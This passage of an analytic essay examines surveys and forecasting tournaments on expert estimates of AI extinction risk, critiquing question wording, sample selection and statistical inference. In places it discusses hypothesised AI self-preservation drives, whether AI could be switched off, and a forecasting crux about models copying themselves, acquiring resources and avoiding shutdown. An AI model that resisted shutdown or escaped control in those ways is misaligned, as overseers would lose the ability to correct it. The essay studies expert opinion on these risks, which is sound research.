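The last argument is weak, because people who are already worried have more reason to think about the subject. The first two are convincing arguments that a typical answer of 5% doesn't really mean one in a million. But many respondents may still use 5% to mean "unlikely but not absurd" and would have accepted 1 in 50 just as readily. AI Impacts could test this by having a random half of its respondents answer in odds, some with the list of rare events and some without.

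### A share of votes reported as a probability

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the odds experiment, made its own wording mistake in the first report from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). LEAP is the institute's repeated survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and the report stated that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance.

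Yarrow Bouchard pointed out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) that the institute had asked panelists to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. A predicted share of votes is not a probability. For example, a pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win.

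The difference can be large, as titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed with an example. Take an expert who believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. The expert also thinks that 90% of the panel would choose "rapid" if progress really were rapid, and that 20% would choose it anyway if it weren't. The expected share is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

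The institute scores answers by their squared error, so the best answer is the expected share, and this expert should write 36% despite believing in a 23% chance. Inferring an expert's belief from their answer is more worrying. An expert with the same view of the panel who wrote 23% would believe in only about a 4% chance of rapid progress. An expert who thought that 60% of the panel would recognize rapid progress, and that nobody would choose it if progress had not been rapid, could also write 23% but believe in a 38% chance.

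Few panelists probably did this calculation. The question ran to three and a half pages, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, with no reminder at the end of what the panel was supposed to predict. At least one superforecaster, David Mathers, said he had misread it. Some people probably gave their own probability of rapid progress and others a share of votes, and nobody can now tell which answers are which.

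The institute corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It also defended the question, because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but the institute can count the panel's votes and score the forecasts against them. Ezra Karger, one of the institute's researchers, argued that asking about the panel also keeps a stubborn member's own opinion out of the forecast. He also argued that the error did not greatly affect the report's main findings.

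Karger is right that a question needs a clear answer before anyone can score it. But a forecast of 50% could come from someone who expects the panel to judge correctly or from someone who thinks it will vote at random, so the forecast is weak evidence of what that person believes about AI. Titotal suggested asking directly for the probability of each scenario and adding separate questions about the panel that the institute can score. That would lengthen the survey, but it seems worth it for a question about the overall speed of AI progress, a subject that only a handful of the report's 18 questions covered.

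### How large a gap has to be

When two groups answer different questionnaires in percentages, a twofold gap between their medians is almost no evidence that the groups differ, because different versions of the extinction question produced a gap that large among similar people. Questionnaires usually differ in several ways at once. If the definition, the deadline and the answer format each doubled the result, the medians would differ eightfold. It is reasonable to ignore gaps smaller than about tenfold unless the questions match closely. Wording can sometimes produce even larger gaps, as when answers about "every task" and "all occupations" differed fifteenfold. If one group answered in percentages and the other in odds beside a list of rare events, a gap of any size is uninformative.

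By this standard, the gap between the audience at the Harvard event (median in the 40–60% band) and Grace's researchers (median 5%) is a borderline case. It is larger than any gap between versions of the extinction question, but the two groups also answered in different formats.

Comparisons are much more reliable when both groups answer the same question in the same format. The worried participants and the skeptics in the adversarial collaboration did this, and their medians still differed about 170-fold, at 20% and 0.12%. Wording can still affect the answers somewhat if the groups use numbers differently. A forecaster used to small probabilities may write 0.1% where a researcher who thinks in whole percentages writes 1%, even if both consider the event very unlikely. This could create a tenfold gap between similar beliefs near the bottom of the scale, but it can't explain a gap as large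 as the one between 0.12% and 20%.

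## Whether researchers who know more about AI safety are more alarmed

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report that in 2023, 55% of AI researchers blamed people's concerns about future AI risks largely or almost entirely on misunderstandings of AI research. Many safety researchers complain instead that their colleagues would worry more if they knew the safety arguments. Two surveys bear on this disagreement because each put the same questions to researchers who differ in proficiency, meaning knowledge of the safety arguments, or in how much they have thought about AI safety.

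### Field's survey of 111 experts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) is the more detailed of the two. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, and about one in ten responded. Most of the people emailed had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Field also wrote to about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and participants in the ERA:AI fellowship in Cambridge, which supported the survey. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers, most of them from that fellowship.

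Field measured knowledge by asking respondents how familiar they were with eight concepts, from "never heard of it" to "know it well". Four were from machine learning: machine learning algorithms, logistic regression, empirical risk minimization and Markov random fields. The other four were from AI safety. The alignment problem is the challenge of making AI systems reliably pursue human values. Scalable oversight means methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals will share some subgoals, such as staying switched on. Coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed.

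Many respondents hardly knew the safety concepts. A third had at most heard of the alignment problem, and 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence. Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

Respondents also rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are the average ratings for five of them:

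| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Advanced AIs will develop self-preservation drives | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

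AGI, short for artificial general intelligence, meant AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

The groups differ most on whether people overstate the risks. They hardly differ on self-preservation drives, which instrumental convergence more or less predicts. About half of all respondents expected these drives to emerge, although most barely knew the term "instrumental convergence". So researchers can accept the idea without knowing its name, and Field's scale probably measures time spent around the safety community as well as understanding. The safety researchers stood out for doubting that an off switch would work and for believing that existing methods could lead to AGI.

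Field sees two worldviews in the answers. People who view AI as a "controllable tool" tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can switch them off and that the risks are overstated. They also want AGI sooner and know less about safety. People who view AI as an "uncontrollable agent" expect self-preservation drives and want researchers to take catastrophic risks seriously. These beliefs are correlated, but the same correlations would appear if respondents were spread along one continuous scale from relaxed to worried, with no distinct camps. Many people also fit neither description well. Since 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, at least 20% agreed with both.

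### Seven people and a correlation of −0.23

Field's main evidence that researchers who know more about AI safety are more alarmed is a correlation of −0.23 between familiarity with instrumental convergence and agreement that the risks are overstated. This correlation is weak, and familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers (0.23² ≈ 0.05). In a sample of this size, a correlation weaker than about 0.2 could easily be due to chance.

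Field reports no correlation without the safety researchers, and a few people who know all the terms and are very worried could produce most of it. The averages for safety researchers all fit a group of exactly seven people. The career percentages fit 86 answers, so those seven were about 8% of the respondents who gave their occupation. The correlation that comes purely from the gap between them and everyone else is roughly

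p(1 − p) × (gap in familiarity) × (gap in agreement) / (spread of familiarity × spread of agreement)

where p is their share of the sample and "spread" means the standard deviation. The gap in agreement is about −1.7 points and its spread is 1.19. Suppose that the safety researchers rated their familiarity two points higher than the others did, on a scale with a spread of 1.3. Then the result is

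0.08 × 0.92 × 2 × (−1.7) / (1.3 × 1.19) ≈ −0.16

The two familiarity figures are guesses, but the seven safety researchers account for most of the −0.23 correlation with any plausible values. Without them, the correlation would be about −0.1, which is too small to distinguish from zero with so few people.

Another of Field's comparisons holds up better. Of the respondents who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI, compared with 41% of the rest. None of the seven safety researchers can have agreed, because their average was only 1.29. Even if all seven were in the knowledgeable group, removing them would raise its 15% only to a little over 20%. The remaining group would have fewer than 20 people, but the result suggests that among other researchers too, those who know about oversight are at least more likely to doubt that we can always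 turn off an AI.

The most concerned respondents were also slightly less familiar with machine learning concepts. This only weakly supports the view of the 55% who blame concern on misunderstandings, because the safety researchers fell behind mainly on difficult topics, such as Markov random fields, that a person can work on modern AI for years without needing. Even among the academics, 44% had at most heard of Markov random fields.

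Field also ran a small experiment to test whether reading about the risks changes people's minds. Each respondent read one of four short passages, chosen at random: the AI researcher Stuart Russell on alignment, the computer scientist Bill Joy on dangerous technologies, the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner on the near future of AI, or a WIRED article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but too little to rule out chance, and the passages had similar effects. Readers found Russell's passage the most convincing.

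The experiment was too small to show that the worldviews resist change, which is how Field interprets the result. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per passage. With groups that small, comparing final answers would reliably detect only differences of about a full point or more on the five-point scale, and five minutes of reading would rarely change anyone's answer that much.

### Thought, seniority and region in the AI Impacts survey

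The AI Impacts survey is much larger, and it offers little evidence that researchers who know more are more alarmed. In the 2023 round, the median estimate of the risk of catastrophe was 5% even among researchers who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines, and those who had thought about them a lot gave similar or somewhat higher estimates.

This doesn't quite contradict Field. Because answers cluster at round numbers, two groups can share a median even if one contains more people who say 20% or 50%. Respondents also judged for themselves how much thought they had given the subject, and someone who has thought a great deal may have spent that time rejecting the arguments. But a strong effect of knowledge should have shown up in a sample this large. If the safety researchers produced most of Field's correlation, then in both surveys ordinary AI researchers who know more about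 safety are at most a little more worried.

Seniority matters little as well. On a separate question, which assumed that high-level machine intelligence will exist, 57.8% of all respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome such as human extinction. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) breaks this down. Among researchers whose work had at least 100 citations the share was 62.3%, and among those with at least 10,000 it was 56.3%. Experience in the field made more difference:

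| Years in current field | Share giving at least 5% |
|---|---|
| 5 or more | 54.4% |
| 10 or more | 51.4% |
| 20 or more | 48.0% |

These groups overlap because anyone with 20 years in the field is also counted in the first two rows, so the table understates the difference between newcomers and veterans. Veterans may have better judgment, or they may have formed their views when AI was much less capable. The pattern seems to conflict with the claim by Samuel Marks, of Anthropic, that more senior AI developers are more concerned, but he was talking about AI company employees and the survey covers published researchers, so both could be true. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were also less likely to take part, responding at 69% of the average rate.

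Researchers in industry and in academia both gave median risks of at least 5%, as did people who had studied in each of the main regions. The clearest difference was between regions. Respondents who did their undergraduate degree in Asia gave higher median risks than those who had studied in North America, and in 2016, 2022 and 2023 they expected high-level machine intelligence significantly sooner. Nobody has attributed this gap to differences in knowledge of AI safety. If background can shift answers this much, a modest gap between specialists and other researchers may also have a cause other than knowledge.

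### Surveys of safety specialists

People who work on AI safety full time give higher figures. In February 2026, the organizers of a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who let the organizers publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

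The question covered every cause, including nuclear war and pandemics, though most of these people work on AI. It also had a deadline, which the main AI Impacts question lacks. The first difference would raise estimates and the second would lower them, and a change of wording can easily produce a median 2.5 times the AI Impacts figure for 2024. It is harder to explain why the least worried of the 59 leaders gave 5%, the median answer of ordinary AI researchers in 2023. The organizers accept that their guest list favored one cluster of views about existential risk, so skeptical safety researchers may not have attended.

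Older surveys found similar alarm and even wider disagreement. In May 2021, a staff member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about AI, surveyed about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. One of the two questions was how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. The 44 respondents gave a median of 30% and a mean of about 40%. The mean was 80% among respondents from MIRI and about 21% among those from OpenAI.

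On the other question, about the same loss resulting from too little technical safety research, the median answer was 20%. The surveyor, a well-connected insider, had once predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organizations would assign a similar claim a probability above 10%. Only 58% of the respondents from those organizations did, so the surveyor had overestimated their pessimism.

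Another survey from around the same time, of 75 researchers, found a median estimate of only 10% for the chance of existential catastrophe from AI. It covered misuse of AI as well as accidents, which should have raised the estimate. But it included only one self-identified MIRI employee, compared with five in the other survey, and its list of possible answers had fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%. Survey results on what AI safety researchers think therefore depend a great deal on who is invited.

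### Eminent researchers disagree

Eminence is another measure of expertise, and the evidence on how alarmed eminent researchers are consists mostly of their public statements. Lists of these statements are unreliable. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives Geoffrey Hinton's probability of catastrophe as 10–20%, while *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives it as 50%, though both used Wikipedia as a source. The first list gives "less than 0.01%" for Yann LeCun, but Field cites a 2023 post by LeCun for "less than 1%", a limit a hundred times higher. Neither list specifies the period these probabilities cover.

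Hinton was more precise in September 2026, when he told the BBC it was not unreasonable to put the risk that AI wipes out humanity in the next ten years at 10%, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He added that nobody knows how to estimate this risk. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had just given almost the same odds for the same outcome and period. Hinton was probably endorsing a figure already in the news, so it would be a mistake to count the two as independent estimates.

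*The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Yoshua Bengio, the third of the 2018 Turing laureates, at 20%. In March 2026 he told Canada's House of Commons that models able to evade human control were "on the horizon", but gave no probability. That September, LeCun was still not worried about extinction. Even with the looser limit of 1% for LeCun, the laureates' estimates differ by a factor of about twenty.

All three won the prize for work on the same methods, so a gap in technical knowledge can't explain much of their disagreement. It looks more like the disagreement between Field's two worldviews. LeCun thinks competent engineers can prevent AI agents from escaping containment, while Hinton talks about creating "beings that may soon be smarter than us".

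Safety researchers at or formerly at the leading companies are more uniform:

- Hubinger considers the current risks low, and the estimate of more than 10% within ten years described a future without proper safeguards, according to Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives the deadline correctly in the article, but the summary above it says "this decade", which ends about six years sooner.
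- Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, gave at least 10% for extinction and called that "ridiculously high", as Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.
- Paul Christiano has 46% in the 2025 list. In September 2026 Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.
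- Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, put extinction at about 50%, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Both figures appear in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026).

These people are eminent within AI safety, so their agreement is further evidence about safety specialists, but it is selective evidence. Nanda and Irving spoke in a video series by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that warns about AI. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade found participants through its own contacts, and that it acknowledges that safety staff are overrepresented and that the people who agreed to take part were mostly those with something to say.

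### Do the arguments persuade people?

Specialists could be more alarmed because the arguments convinced them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes the best illustration of persuasion, an event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of MIRI and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Soares and Kestin surveyed attendees before and after the event, and matched the answers of 89 of the roughly 180 attendees.

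The median answer for extinction or disempowerment rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. The change depended on how much people had already heard about the subject:

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
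| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

So an hour of argument can make newcomers more worried, but nobody checked whether the change lasted. They had also just listened to a well-known pessimist and may have felt some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll. The 20% of self-described experts who became less worried were two people, too few to show that expertise protects against persuasion.

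Before the event, people who had heard a great deal about the subject were not significantly more worried than people who had heard only a little. If learning the arguments were the main cause of alarm, the well-informed attendees should have given higher figures. Every group arrived worried, probably because a talk with that title attracts worried people. Attendees also had to assume in their answers that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which may have raised every group's figures.

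Attendees who came to hear the case for doom may also be easier to persuade than most people. The skeptics in the adversarial collaboration barely changed their views, despite far longer exposure to the arguments. The arguments probably influence people who are new and open to them, but have much less effect on people who have already made up their minds.

### Do worried people choose the field?

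Selection can do more than fill a lecture hall. It could produce the summit leaders' median of 25% even if studying AI safety never changed anyone's mind. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 26% of researchers gave at least a 25% chance of extinction or disempowerment, as Portfolio reports. At least half of the summit leaders gave 25% or more. Suppose that researchers with such high estimates are *k* times as likely as others to become safety leaders. To get from 26% to half,

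0.26k / (0.26k + 0.74) = 0.5

which gives *k* ≈ 2.8. Someone who thinks there is a 25% chance of disaster is surely at least three times as likely to devote a career to preventing it as someone who thinks the danger is negligible. The calculation ignores the differences between the two questions, and many safety leaders never published in machine learning. But it shows that the gap between specialists and other researchers is no larger than ordinary career choices would produce.

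Selection also fits the AI Impacts result, since worried people would think and read more about the subject, but so does learning, since studying the subject would make people more worried. The difference was small, which suggests that neither process is strong among researchers who treat safety as a side interest. The gap is large only for people who make safety their profession, and selection should be strongest among them. Years of full-time study might also persuade people in a way that occasional reading doesn't, and none of these surveys can rule that out.

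Because of this selection, the number of worried safety researchers is weak evidence for the arguments that worry them. Many of them would have been worried before they knew the details. They can still be right, just as people who want to be doctors are right that disease is worth fighting.

### Do incentives shape the answers?

Financial and career incentives could bias the figures in either direction. A safety researcher's funding and status depend on other people taking the danger seriously, and someone who decides the risk is tiny has little reason to stay in the job. Talk of extinction can serve as advertising for AI companies because it implies that their products are extraordinarily powerful. But it also invites regulation, and employees who think their work might kill everyone have to justify continuing to do it.

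Employees in the Palisade videos said their concerns were sincere and their companies celebrate people who build new models more than people who urge caution. According to International Business Times, Jacob Coxon said executives moderate their language in public and express fear in private. If so, company incentives mostly lower the figures that outsiders hear. But Mary Phuong of DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her. Nanda said he would leave if he didn't believe his work reduced the risk. His work may well reduce it, but a person in his position would need to believe that in order to stay.

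Asking researchers can't settle this, because people are poor judges of how their salaries affect their opinions. Comparing groups helps a little. Researchers in industry and academia gave AI Impacts similar answers, and Field's 14 industry respondents were only 0.3 points more inclined than academics to call the risks overstated, which could easily be chance. If working for a company strongly distorted people's views, there should be a visible gap. However, "industry" includes many employers with no stake in frontier AI.

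Pay from AI companies doesn't fully explain high estimates, either. In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, risk specialists gave high probabilities of catastrophe by 2030. Only 4% of those who named an employer worked at a frontier AI company, and nearly half worked at universities. They may have had academic incentives to emphasize the risks they study, but few were promoting an AI product.

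### How to separate the explanations

All of these comparisons are limited because researchers measured people after they had chosen a career. A better study would recruit several thousand machine learning students before they specialize and ask them every year, in the same words, for the probability of extinction or disempowerment. If the students who later went into AI safety were already more worried than their classmates in the first year, that would be selection. If their estimates rose more after they entered the field than those of classmates who had started out equally worried, that would point to learning or the influence of new colleagues.

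The researchers would need an experiment to tell those two apart. They could pay students to take one of three randomly assigned courses: one on the case for AI risk, one on the best objections to it, and one on an unrelated technical subject. A twenty-hour course would be a fairer test than Field's five minutes, and a follow-up a year later would show whether any change lasted. The students would also have to explain each side's arguments in their own words, because recognizing terms like "instrumental convergence" is a poor test of understanding.

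The experiment would have to be fairly large. By a common rule of thumb, each group needs 16/d² people, where *d* is the difference to detect, in standard deviations. Detecting a modest effect of 0.3 would take about 180 students per course, eight times as many as read each of Field's passages.

The effect of incentives would need a separate test. Researchers could anonymously survey AI company employees for their estimates, then ask the same people again after they leave and no longer hold shares. A control group of employees who stay would show how much estimates change without leaving. People who quit in protest would distort the comparison, so the best evidence would come from people who left for unrelated reasons, such as a partner's job in another city.

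## The 2022 tournament between superforecasters and domain experts

Surveys of AI researchers can't show whether better forecasters are more or less alarmed, because few respondents have a forecasting record. In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute put the same questions to superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasts, and domain experts, who know about the dangers. It then paid them to persuade each other.

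### How the tournament worked

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, probably 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but she probably swapped the numbers, because she also reports that 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions. The experts worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats, climate change or existential risk in general. About 30 counted as AI specialists and about ten as nuclear specialists.

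Participants first gave private forecasts with written reasons. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage the organizers merged these into mixed teams, and in the fourth each team reviewed the other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their numbers at every stage. Everyone gave probabilities of catastrophe and extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100, and also answered a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions. Extinction was defined as the human population falling below 5,000, so it did not require everyone to die.

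The institute set aside money to reward accurate short-run forecasts in 2024 and 2030, and gave cash prizes for the explanations that teammates voted most useful. Long-run forecasts were harder to reward, since few people will work harder for $10 paid in 2100. For those questions, participants also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and earned money for being close. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, who helped run the tournament, described an earlier test of this method on 1,500 members of the public, using questions with known answers. People paid to predict superforecasters' forecasts were about as accurate as people paid for accuracy, and both groups were more accurate than people with no incentive.

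The figures that the institute mainly reports are the participants' own beliefs, though, and no payment depended on those.

### What the two groups forecast

These are the median forecasts for 2100:

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | All fields |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | All fields |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% | AI specialists |
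| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% | AI specialists |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | Nuclear specialists |

The 6% estimate for extinction comes from experts in every field and covers every cause, so it isn't AI specialists' estimate of the risk from AI. That estimate is 3%, based on 29 people.

The small percentages are also less exact than they look. The superforecasters' medians for extinction from AI, nuclear war, pathogens and natural events such as asteroids add up to about 0.47%, less than half their 1% median for all causes. Participants forecast the total separately, and medians don't have to add up, but a gap that large is a reason to give little weight to the difference between 0.4% and 0.8%, for example.

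The gap between the groups depends heavily on the date:

| Extinction from AI by | Superforecasters | AI specialists | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

The gap between the two groups' forecasts is wider in percentage points for later dates, because both groups' figures rise, but it is much smaller as a ratio. A superforecaster can consider extinction almost unthinkable by 2030 but only unlikely by 2100.

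A survey after the tournament produced the same pattern. The institute asked 78 superforecasters and 23 AI specialists to assume that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. It defined this as cheap AI that can fully replace human labor or that transforms the world just as deeply. On that assumption, the superforecasters gave extinction by 2100 a 1% chance and the specialists gave it 6%. For extinction by 2200, the figures were 3% and 7%, so the specialists' estimate was little more than twice the superforecasters'.

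The two groups' expectations about the technology were much closer. The median superforecaster expected an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, in 2060, and the median AI specialist expected one in 2046. The superforecasters expected AI to have written three New York Times bestsellers by 2050, and the specialists by 2038. The groups disagreed more about how such systems would affect the world. The AI specialists gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. That ratio is about as large as the one for extinction, even though the growth question doesn't involve deaths. So part of the disagreement about catastrophe is a disagreement about whether AI will change things quickly at all.

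### AI compared with other dangers

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. This is true in percentage points, but the ratios for extinction are nearly identical. The AI specialists' median was about eight times the superforecasters', and the nuclear specialists' was about seven times. Something that isn't specific to AI must explain why specialists give such high figures, unless two separate causes happen to have effects of similar size.

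Experts and superforecasters both gave about a 0.004% chance of extinction from natural events such as asteroid impacts, so it can't be that experts are simply careless with small numbers. Karger had thought beforehand that experts might be more worried about everything, and took this result as evidence against that. The groups disagreed more about biological risk, though less than about AI. The experts gave an 8% chance of a severe natural pandemic by 2100 and the superforecasters 4%, according to the writer Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten. The groups also nearly agreed on how much the climate will warm. Alexander concluded that they agreed wherever there was a clear historical record and disagreed about things that had never happened. The institute kept the probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from pathogens out of the main tournament because its funders worried about spreading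 dangerous information. In the survey afterward, superforecasters gave pathogens a 1.8% chance of causing a catastrophe and a 0.012% chance of causing extinction, both lower than their figures for AI.

Participants who gave high estimates of AI risk also tended to give high estimates of biological and nuclear risk. Expertise in AI can't be the whole explanation, because knowing how neural networks work doesn't teach a person about nuclear weapons. Karger thinks the estimates partly reflect how fragile or resilient people believe the world to be. He also allows that someone could give higher estimates for all three risks because they expect AI to make the other two worse.

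Participants gave AI high priority even when they thought a catastrophe unlikely. When the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters put nuclear war ahead of AI only in the survey after the tournament, and only when they had to divide $50 billion in a world that was not yet spending anything on any of the risks. They seem to have thought that AI was less likely than nuclear war to cause a catastrophe but more neglected.

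### Why months of debate changed so little

The median AI specialist initially put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 6%, and finished at 3%. The median superforecaster went from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap in percentage points roughly halved, but because both groups lowered their estimates, the ratio between the medians only fell from 12 to 8. If each group had treated the other as equally well informed, the two medians would have met somewhere in between.

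Even the specialists' drop from 6% to 3% may not have come from persuasion. Karger points out that other news about AI safety arrived during those months. Also, 51% of the experts left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If the most worried specialists were the most likely to leave, the median could have fallen without anyone changing their mind. Karger believes the people who left wouldn't have moved much, but there are no later forecasts from them to test this.

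Several participants blamed the format. Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters, wrote in an account quoted by Astral Codex Ten that the persuasion was spread too thinly over 59 questions. The organizers asked people to concentrate on at least 15 of them. McCluskey would have preferred to argue about a few central ones, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability. Others recalled arguing through written comments with a dozen mostly anonymous users and waiting more than a week for a reply. One had forgotten the subject by the time the reply came. Karger read the exchanges as they happened and found some excellent. He compared others to two ten-year-olds arguing about something neither understood. Sometimes an expert would cite the philosopher Toby Ord's book on existential risk, and a superforecaster would answer that this was just one philosopher's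 opinion.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer a less flattering explanation for the stubbornness. They argue that it would be puzzling in people who were carefully sifting evidence, but makes sense if people look for support for what they already think when they don't risk embarrassment. Forecasters run that risk when they make predictions for 2024, but not for 2100. In support, the researchers report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were.

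The overestimate is good evidence of a bias because people got a checkable fact wrong. The difference between short-run and long-run forecasts is weaker evidence, because someone who sincerely expects slow progress followed by an explosion would also make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and extreme ones for 2100. Karger made nearly the same point when he told Rodriguez and Harris that an exponential curve is hard to tell from a flat line near its beginning. The explanation should also apply to the superforecasters, who moved even less in percentage points and were just as safe from being proved wrong about 2100.

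### Eleven skeptics and eleven worried participants

The institute then gave a smaller group much more time on one subject. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the adversarial collaboration they ran in April and May 2023 between 11 skeptics and 11 people worried about AI. The skeptics had given very low figures in the tournament. Critics had said that the tournament's experts did not represent the case for concern well, so the organizers looked for worried participants through Open Philanthropy and the effective altruism movement.

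The two groups argued online and on video calls and questioned outside experts. The median worried participant spent 31 hours on this, and the median skeptic spent 80. They forecast the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse that lasted at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or world output below $1 trillion a year. A permanent AI takeover that left most people alive and the economy running would not have counted, so the forecasts may leave out part of what the worried group feared.

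The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the skeptics' barely moved from 0.1%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, six of the worried participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them attributed the change to the attention that policymakers and the public began giving AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4. So the news caused much of even this five-point drop. Both groups could summarize the other's arguments well, so poor discussion alone probably doesn't explain the tournament's result.

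Much of the work went into finding cruxes, which here means questions that resolve by 2030 and would change a person's forecast for 2100. For each of about 40 candidates, participants gave the probability of a "yes" and their forecast of catastrophe after a "yes" and after a "no". The institute illustrates the method with a worried participant at 25% who sees a 20% chance of some reassuring event. The forecast would drop to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. The average, weighted by the chance of each answer, has to equal the present forecast:

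0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

If the average were higher than 25%, the participant would already expect to be more worried in 2030 and so should be more worried now. A good crux therefore has a fair chance of moving the forecast a long way in at least one direction. At least half of each group had a question roughly this informative or better. The institute estimates that a question roughly this informative has 5% to 10% of the value of learning from an oracle whether the catastrophe happens.

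The question that would have done most to bring the groups together was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A "yes" would have raised the skeptics' risk estimate from about 0.1% to 1%, but they thought that answer had only about a 1% chance. A "no" would have lowered their estimate to about 0.09%. It would also have reassured the worried group, since years of progress would have passed without these abilities appearing. On average, the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

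The groups mostly wanted different evidence. A year-long war between major powers would have alarmed the worried participants, perhaps because they expected governments to respond by rushing to develop AI. The skeptics wanted to know whether a technology able to kill everyone was likely to exist by 2100, and whether AI would deliberately swing a democratic election. Each side gave far more weight to its own peers changing their minds than to the other side's experts doing so. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI abilities, which dominate public argument about AI, were not strong cruxes. By the participants' own account, faster progress would not have been enough to make them agree.

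Their account could be wrong, since Karger knows of no good data on whether people can predict how they will change their minds. The team also measured the effect of each question separately, and several surprises in the same direction might change people's minds much more than one would. The team couldn't ask about every combination of answers, because 40 yes-or-no questions have over a trillion.

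### Base rates and novelty

The groups disagreed a little about many things, so resolving any single question could not close the gap. The worried group expected AI to far surpass humans sooner and to acquire dangerous goals more often. The skeptics thought killing every human would remain difficult even for a very advanced AI, and they had more faith in society's response. They gave a 20% chance, compared with the worried group's 4%, that people would build powerful AI by 2100 and then not deploy it widely, because of cost or a collective decision.

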